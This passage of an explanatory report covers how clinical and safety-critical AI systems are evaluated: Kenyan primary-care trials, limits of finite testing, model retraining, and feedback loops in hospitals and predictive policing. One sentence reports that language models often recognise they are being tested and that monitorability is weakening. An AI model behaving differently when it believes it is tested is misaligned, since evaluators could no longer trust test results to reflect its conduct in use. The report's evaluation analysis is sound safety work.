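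An infant with a fever and low oxygen levels died during that first month. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the child's breathing. A component test would have scored these alerts as correct, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

Part of the improvement in error rates may be in the record rather than in the care, because the physicians rated written notes and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

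Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They ran a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns treatments to whole groups at random. Each group was one clinician's patients, because clinicians who learn from the tool would carry that knowledge over to patients they treat without it. The trial ran from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, and the main analysis covers 9,347 patients.

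The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know each patient's group judged the reported events.

The table sets the two studies side by side. The 95% interval is, roughly, the range of effects that fit the data.

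| Study | Measure | Result with the tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Diagnostic errors | 16.0% fewer | 6.9% to 24.2% fewer |
| Korom and colleagues | Treatment errors | 12.7% fewer | 6.8% to 18.3% fewer |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Odds multiplied by 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Odds multiplied by 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
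| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure within 14 days | Odds multiplied by 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

In the last row, the adjusted odds of treatment failure are 23% lower with the tool, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). The adjustment accounts for the clinic and the clinician. The share of patients whose clinician had the tool varied between clinics, from 1,088 with and 401 without at one to 90 with and 585 without at another. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with that of the clinic. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, although it depends on a statistical model. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool.

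### Why better decisions may not show up in outcomes

In both studies, physicians judged the decisions to be better, but neither found a clear benefit to patients. These results are compatible because many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so most errors do not lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If both figures were right, about 5 of every 72 prevented errors would otherwise have led to a treatment failure within two weeks.

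Other harms, such as those from untreated high blood pressure, may appear years after a 14-day follow-up ends. Patients' health also depends on much that happens outside the clinic, and the tool can only help if clinicians act on its advice. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts from the trial, experts rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%.

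An outcome measure can also reflect something other than the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients probably expected a drug and were dissatisfied without one. If researchers counted visits to other clinics as failures, a tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could appear harmful.

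The trial's interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The result makes an effect that large unlikely, but the tool could still have a smaller benefit, no effect or slight harm. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

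The same caution applies to safety. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to it. But the researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and they had not decided in advance how much extra harm would be unacceptable. A clinic manager's reasons to use the tool are better-rated decisions, a possible benefit to patients and a model cost of four cents per patient. These may justify continuing to use it, but they don't show that it prevents treatment failures.

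### Better than whom?

The Penda studies compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. A different comparison can reverse the conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) showed this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

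To compare different tasks, they measured each difference relative to how much scores normally vary. On this scale, people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64, a medium to large effect. But people with AI did worse, by an average of 0.23, than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone, so leaving the task to the stronger one would on average have given better results.

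The result depended largely on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, while together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

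These experiments are now dated, and their results varied widely. Most involved decision tasks in which a person had the final word. As AI improves, adding a person will probably lower accuracy on more tasks, as it did with the hotel reviews. This does not by itself justify removing the person, because the experiments measured performance on a set task and not, for example, who notices when the task has changed.

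The right comparison depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. Retinal screening software could issue results by itself, so a health service should compare nurses using the software against both the software alone and current practice. The constructed hospital's tool cannot examine or treat patients, so the hospital is choosing between nurses with the tool and nurses without it. The relevant test is the easier one of whether nurses with the tool do better than nurses alone.

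### Designing a joint trial

For the hypothetical hospital, a sound trial would start with the nurses who will use the tool, on ordinary shifts with their usual number of patients. It should include night staff and temporary staff, and all participants should get only the training that the hospital can keep providing. If researchers stand by to explain each alert, the results will reflect their help as well as the tool.

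The comparison group should work without alerts while the software runs silently, as it did at Penda. The hospital can then see which warnings the software would have shown and whether the nurses noticed the deterioration without them. The hospital should assign the tool at random, because wards that volunteer may be better staffed or more enthusiastic.

Assigning individual nurses at random would be simple, but nurses on the same ward talk to each other and share patients, so the tool would also affect the comparison group. Assigning whole wards avoids this, but the hospital uses the tool on only two medical wards. With one ward in each group, nobody could separate the effect of the tool from other differences between the wards. The hospital could run the trial with other hospitals. It could also switch the alerts on and off in randomly chosen weeks, although habits nurses learn in one week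 would carry over into the next.

The researchers have to choose the main outcome before they see any results, because otherwise they could pick whichever measure looks good. Deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care matter most, but they may be too rare for a small trial. The time from a patient's first abnormal readings to the doctor's arrival is available for every deteriorating patient and corresponds to the 90-minute limit from the hazard analysis. It is a reasonable main outcome if there is good evidence that earlier treatment helps these patients. The researchers should still count deaths and transfers. They should also track false alarms and delays for patients who triggered no alert, because nurses who answer more alerts have less time for other patients.

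A tool can work well on average but badly for some groups of patients, so the researchers should decide in advance which groups to examine, such as older patients, patients who speak little English, and patients admitted at night. Results for small groups are uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between subgroups, but with 196 treatment failures in the whole trial, they could have missed a considerable difference. If a group is too small to support a conclusion, the hospital should not claim that the tool works for that group.

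The trial should also last long enough for nurses to get past their first weeks with the tool. Penda's first-month results would have underestimated what the tool could do after software changes and coaching. Other effects, such as a loss of skill among nurses who rely on alerts, may take many months to appear.

A long trial conflicts with the hospital's quarterly retraining, since a six-month trial would span at least two versions of the model. The hospital could freeze the model during the trial, but the result would then apply to a model that is six months old when the trial ends. If the hospital lets the updates continue, the trial tests the tool together with the way the hospital updates it. This is closer to how the ward will work, but the result is an average over several versions and could mask a harmful one.

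## How much a finite test can show

The Nairobi trial, like most tests, was too small to detect rare harms. How rare a failure a test can detect depends mainly on the number of cases, and the calculation is simplest when the test finds no failures.

### A perfect record

Suppose a system fails in any one trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, testers look for the *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

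(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or 29,956, trials without a failure. If they decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they need about 47,400 trials.

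A system whose true failure rate is above the limit would pass a test at 95% confidence at most one time in twenty, so a hospital that tests a new version every quarter may eventually pass a bad one by luck. The probability that a system that has passed is good also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test, so it need not be 95%.

Suppose the example hospital admits 600 patients a quarter to its two medical wards and counts a failure whenever a patient deteriorates without a timely alert. A quarter with no failures shows that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 200 admissions. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 50 quarters without a failure, or twelve and a half years, and the developers would retrain the model about 50 times in that time.

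### How many miles for a road death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to self-driving cars. Crashes involving human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

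Cars about as safe as human drivers will probably have some fatal crashes over such a distance, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to answer two harder questions.

| What the miles should establish, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
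| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a developer can estimate the injury rate with far less driving. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones.

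In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called Kalra and Paddock's timescale of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles silly. He noted that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before selling the cars. Putting 100,000 cars on the road would already expose the public to the risk that the test is supposed to measure.

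### Starting from what is already known

Civil aviation sets an even harder target, frequently quoted as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for an airliner. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft in constant flight. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing cannot support claims of this kind.

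Littlewood and Strigini framed the question in Bayesian terms, asking how far an assessor should revise prior probabilities after watching a system operate. If the assessor has little other evidence, the revision is modest. In that case, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has roughly an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Strigini wrote in the exchange with Jones that the hours an airliner flies before certification added almost no support to its makers' claims. He and Littlewood also found such claims implausible given the other evidence offered for them.

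Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini helped to develop, partly addresses the limits of finite testing. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Hardly anyone can justify a prior in full detail, and those details strongly affect the result when few or no failures are observed. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a limited belief that the evidence supports. The calculation then gives the lowest confidence that results from any prior consistent with that belief.

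Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) revisited the road-death example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose that, before any road tests, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is all assigned to the car being only just worse than human drivers, because such a car could easily go a long way without a death. The odds that the car is good enough are then 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death.

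An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9. The test would have to multiply these odds by 171, which raises the requirement to 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure. Prior evidence can therefore reduce or increase the testing required. The method also requires much more testing once failures occur. After one death, even the assessor with 90% confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand.

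Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program may contain no faults, but Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider this implausible for machine learning because failures in learned models are too easy to find. The best prior evidence will therefore usually concern the parts of a system that do not learn. The constructed hospital has an equivalent of the emergency stop only if nurses keep making their normal observations whether or not the tool alerts them.

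### What counts as a trial

All these calculations depend on the assumption that the test cases resemble the cases in use. The operational profile gives the probability of each kind of input in use. Bensalem and colleagues define a model's failure rate as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, so the same model's failure rate can differ between operational profiles.

Suppose the hospital's model misses 1 in 100 patients with a particular kidney disease and makes no other errors. If these patients make up 1% of the test cases, the overall failure rate in the test is 1 in 10,000. On a ward where they make up 10%, it is 1 in 1,000. Adding more test cases in the original proportions would only give a more precise estimate of the first rate. Testers could include more patients with the disease, which is a good way to find faults, but they would then have to weight the results by how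 common these patients are on the ward.

With language models, a test case may be unrepresentative simply because it is a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, and that current models often consider that they are being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

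Repeated estimates for the same patient are not independent trials. If the hospital's 600 patients stay for five days each and the tool recalculates every hour, it produces 72,000 estimates a quarter. Someone who treated each estimate as an independent trial could claim a failure rate below 1 in 24,000 after one quarter without a failure. But successive estimates for a patient use nearly the same data, so an error at 2:00 will probably recur at 3:00. In the extreme case, all 120 estimates for a patient are right or wrong together, and the hospital has only 600 trials. Patients may not be fully independent either, for example if a faulty analyser affects a whole ward for a week.

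Statisticians can model some of this dependence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the chance of a failure immediately after another failure differ from the overall chance of failure. The assessor then has to state and justify how confident they are that failures cluster, instead of assuming that test results are independent.

The failure count is also only as accurate as the judgements about which events were failures. People may disagree about the definition of a failure, and even when they agree, the facts can be hard to establish. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one, or there may have been no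 danger. An investigator has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation that may be wrong.

The hospital faces the same difficulty whenever a nurse responds to an alert and the patient stays stable. Running the software silently, as Penda did for its comparison group, avoids part of the problem because nobody acts on the alerts. However, cases in which clinicians treat a patient early on their own initiative remain ambiguous.

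Records also need enough detail. A log may record that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or braked for no reason. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who have only such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

### 271 million miles and many versions

The remaining assumption is that the system stays the same throughout the count. It did not in the largest body of evidence on driverless cars, which comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around five US cities. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury, which works out at about 3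 serious or fatal crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

These differences are too large to be due to chance, and other researchers can check them because Waymo publishes the underlying data. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and includes no city with much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also cite the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads. The adjustment does not account for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. None of this seems likely to explain a 95% difference, but it limits where the result applies.

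The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it is not enough to answer their question, because their figure is for miles driven without a death and is based on the average death rate for all American roads. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

The miles also come from many software and hardware releases. Waymo pools them because smaller groups would give less certain results, and notes that recent releases carry more weight because the fleet has grown. A bad release can therefore go unnoticed in the pooled rate, as it can in a hospital trial that spans several updates. Suppose the newest release had driven the last 10 million miles and was no safer than the average human driver. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, it would have had about two serious crashes.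 The total would rise from 3 to 5, and the headline figure would fall from 95% to 91%.

Testing one release by itself is feasible for some harms. By the 3/*n* rule, a release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its serious crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. According to Quartz, the fleet had passed 220 million miles by the end of March, so it drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. If every car ran the same release, 14 million miles would take about four weeks. At the same pace, 275 million miles would take more than a year, and the release would have to stay unchanged throughout.

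The pooled record is better evidence about Waymo's process for producing and approving releases. So far, that process has led to versions that, on average, crash much less than people do. Waymo uses the data this way, to check a process that evaluates each release before deployment. Anyone who relies on the record for the next release assumes that the process will work as well as before, including for changes unlike any it has handled.

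### How much of the old count carries over

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows tests to support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, because a new version can fail on different inputs. Retraining may correct ten errors but introduce a new one, which earlier tests could not have revealed because the old model handled that case correctly. In conventional software, engineers can often identify modules that a change left unmodified, but retraining can alter every parameter in a model, so there may be no unmodified part.

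Starting again from zero after every change is also unreasonable if there are good grounds to think that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version needs, depending on how confident the assessor is that it is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles from the earlier example and the developer then updates it. If the assessor is certain, all the old miles count and no more are necessary. With 99% confidence, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. With 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

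That last figure is so high because the assessor had direct evidence that the old version met its safety target, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. Someone with equally strong direct evidence about the new version could ignore the old one and would need only 69 million miles. Beyond a certain point, more miles driven by the old version also stop helping. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, but does not reduce the doubt about whether the update made things worse.

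Reusing operational evidence is easier to defend when the software stays fixed and only the surroundings change, because people can measure the surroundings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and on this basis they assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter situations without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones, which is still better than discarding the winter evidence. They leave changes to the software itself for future work.

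The hospital can get some evidence about a retrained model by running it and the old model on the same stored admissions. The new model can fail on a patient only if the old one also failed or if the two gave different alerts. Its failure rate therefore cannot exceed the old model's rate plus the share of patients on whom they differ. Suppose the alerts differ, in content or timing, for 24 of 12,000 stored admissions, or 0.2%. If the upper limit on the old model's failure rate was 0.5%, the new model's is about 0.7%, plus a margin for sampling error, as long as the stored patients resemble the coming quarter's. Nobody has to judge 12,000 outcomes, and doctors can review the 24 records where the alerts differ. If the alerts differ for 8% of patients, the old model's test result is of little use, and the new model needs its own test.

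## How use changes the system after the test

Comparing two models on stored admissions is informative only if those admissions resemble the coming quarter's. Once a tool is in use, its alerts can make new admissions differ from the stored ones, because alerts affect which patients get treatment, what staff record and how staff work. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the people, data or rules that later shape the system. Even a frozen version that passed its test can end up in a setting that its own use has altered.

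### Predictions that change their own data

A forecast about a person often affects that person, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

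Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. In their framework, deploying model *θ* produces a distribution of cases *D*(*θ*), where each case *Z* consists of a person's features and outcome. The loss *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) measures how wrong the model is about case *Z*. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) over cases *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

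A component test before release can't measure this, because its cases come from before the model was in use. The formula contains *θ* twice, so changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases they have to fit.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use has produced, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. In an illustrative version of their example, the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and every ten points added to the prediction raise the true chance by three points. Developers who train on the first data get a model that predicts 60%. Once they deploy it, the true chance is 63%. They retrain, predict 63%, and the chance rises to 63.9%.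 The process settles at the stable model, which predicts 64.3%, because there its prediction equals the true chance.

The optimal model predicts 75%, although the true chance is then only 67.5%. Its average squared error is 0.225, against 0.230 for the stable model, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. This is harmless with coins, but performative risk is a poor goal by itself when the predictions are about patients, since a hospital could make deaths easier to predict by withdrawing treatment from the patients most likely to die.

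Retraining settles down only if the data do not react too strongly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues state the condition with three quantities:

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the furthest that the distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters.
- *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
- *γ* is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A large *γ* means that the data pin down the best model firmly.

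If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round leaves at most a fraction *εβ*/*γ* of the previous distance to that model. In the coin example, each round left 30% of the distance.

If the condition fails, retraining may never converge. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. Each retrained model fits the last round's data perfectly and is completely wrong about the next, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Even when retraining does converge, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the stable model can be far from optimal.

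A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would raise no alarm at the stable point, whatever effect the model was having on people. Before that point, it would report a distribution shift, and the usual response is to retrain, which continues the loop. Knowing whether the model is causing the drift would help, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem for data streams. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether predictions affect outcomes, using deliberate interventions on a number of cases. A team can repeat the test as part of its monitoring, since the answer may change.

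### Where the police look

The data can also mislead when predictions affect only where people look for an outcome, not the outcome itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to areas where earlier records show crime. It represents these records as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, and each ball stands for a recorded incident, with its colour showing the area. Every morning, the model draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an incident there, the model adds another ball of that colour.

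In the following constructed run, both areas have the same crime rate, and an officer finds an incident on half of all visits to each. The urn starts with one ball for each area.

| Day | Chance of a visit to A | Officer goes to | Incident found | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | Yes | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | No | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 67% | A | Yes | 3, 1 |
| 4 | 75% | B | Yes | 3, 2 |
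| 5 | 60% | A | Yes | 4, 2 |

Area A now has twice as many records as B and a 67% chance of the next visit. Such early luck does not average out. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of visits to A is equally likely to be any figure between 0% and 100%. An officer who chose an area at random each day would eventually learn that the two areas are the same.

Slightly different crime rates produce a more extreme result. Suppose the officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would give B 52.4% of visits. When the officer visits both equally often, B supplies 52.4% of new records. But once B's share of the balls has risen to 52.4%, it supplies 54.8% of new records, and its share keeps climbing. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to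 B.

They also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded incidents. The area with the higher estimate should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation moved towards sending it 100%. Adding crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where the police are, reduced the error but did not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records. If police go to A 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the incidents they find there and 10% of those they find in B. With equal crime rates, A then contributes 90% × 10% = 9% and B contributes 10% × 90% = 9%, so the records reflect the crime rates. When the researchers filtered the input of PredPol, a commercial policing program, in this way, its simulated predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they stayed noisy. The proof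 and the remedy both assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. The researchers acknowledge that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that the remedy might not work if this assumption is false.

The program would look successful to a monitor, because it predicts crime in B and the police keep finding crime there. Incidents per visit, at 10% and 11%, would be more informative, but someone has to keep visiting A to measure them. Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. It could also arise in the constructed hospital if nurses take readings more often from patients the tool has flagged. They would then record more abnormal readings from those patients, and the data for the next model would give more support for flagging them.

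### A tool that looks worse because it works

Doctors predict deterioration so they can prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) distinguishes self-fulfilling loops, in which a prediction leads to decisions that confirm it, from self-negating loops, in which people respond by preventing the predicted outcome. A hospital wants a warning tool to create self-negating loops, but preventing the predicted outcomes makes the tool's predictions look wrong.

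Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in the constructed hospital would deteriorate without the tool. The tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Precision is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, and sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the tool flags. Suppose also that early treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Treatment saves half of the 80 |
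|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100, or 80% | 40 of 60, or 67% |

The tool has prevented 40 deteriorations, but both measures have fallen. If pairs of patients with the same flag count as half, the AUC also falls, from 0.83 to 0.75. A manager who saw only these three measures might switch the tool off.

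The manager might also be right to do so, because a failing tool could produce the same records. The right-hand column would be identical if only 60 patients had been going to deteriorate this time, the model had found 40 of them, and treatment had no effect. Nobody can tell from these records alone whether the tool is saving 40 patients or none.

Retraining on the records makes things worse because they combine the patients' illness with the effect of treatment. Patients like the 200 now appear to have a 20% risk, so if the tool alerts nurses at a risk of 30%, the new model will not flag them. In the following quarter, 80 of them deteriorate without a warning. The developers retrain again, the estimate returns to 40% and the alerts come back. As long as each model learns only from the latest quarter, the hospital alternates between 60 and 100 deteriorations per 1,000 patients. Including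 older records would reduce the swings, but the estimate would still mix treated and untreated risk.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that this can happen more generally. They assume that a higher score always leads to more treatment and so lowers the actual risk. With repeated retraining, the score can settle at a value that matches the risk remaining after the treatment it leads to. But if, near that value, raising the score by one percentage point leads to enough treatment to lower the actual risk by a percentage point or more, the score ends up alternating between two values.

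Neither result is desirable. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A stable score might put the risk at 30%. Doctors would then give moderate treatment, which would lower the risk to 30%. The score would look accurate, but the person would not get the treatment that a 50% untreated risk calls for.

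Using one model can also make another less accurate. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, a 2023 simulation study, used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. A new model for deaths lost 8% to 15% if a model for kidney injury was already in use, because treatment for the kidneys had changed the data. These losses depend on assumptions about how doctors respond, so they are not forecasts for any real hospital. Even so, a hospital checking one model needs to know which others are in use.

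### Predictions that make themselves true

The opposite loop is more dangerous because it makes the model look accurate. A model may predict that a patient will probably die, which leads doctors to replace life-saving treatment with comfort care, and the patient dies. The prediction then matches the recorded outcome, whether or not treatment would have worked.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre is now treating the patients who benefit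 least, and those who would have benefited die earlier than before. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model distinguishes them at least as well as it did before.

The paper then derives what a change in AUC means in a simple case with two groups of patients, where doctors treated either all patients or none before the model was introduced.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | A rise in AUC means | A fall in AUC means |
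|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with good prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with good prospects | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example fits the last row of the table, and the hospital's warning tool roughly fits the first. The table is unsuitable as a diagnostic chart because it assumes a constant mix of patients, and real hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody. But it shows that an alarm for falling accuracy can be misleading.

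Calibration is also an unreliable guide. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in the same simple setting, that if a model is well calibrated on the old data and stays so after doctors start using it, it has not changed any outcomes. In the constructed hospital, the model predicts a 40% risk for flagged patients, but the observed rate on the ward is 20%. That difference is the tool's benefit, and a rule requiring the two figures to match would reward a tool that nobody acted on.

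### What happens to unassisted skill

Using a tool can also change its users. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors who regularly use software that marks suspicious spots find fewer adenomas when it is off.

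Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the software was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex and the reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the odds before the introduction.

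This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed between the periods could have caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies almost doubled, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors might examine the bowel faster, and the study has no data on how long they took. The drop was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Detection fell most at two centres that had started with high rates, as one would expect if those rates had partly been luck. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

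In a letter questioning the interpretation of the result, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who hand part of a task to a reliable tool practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is missing or wrong. The letter discusses what follows from the result and leaves open whether the result is correct. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

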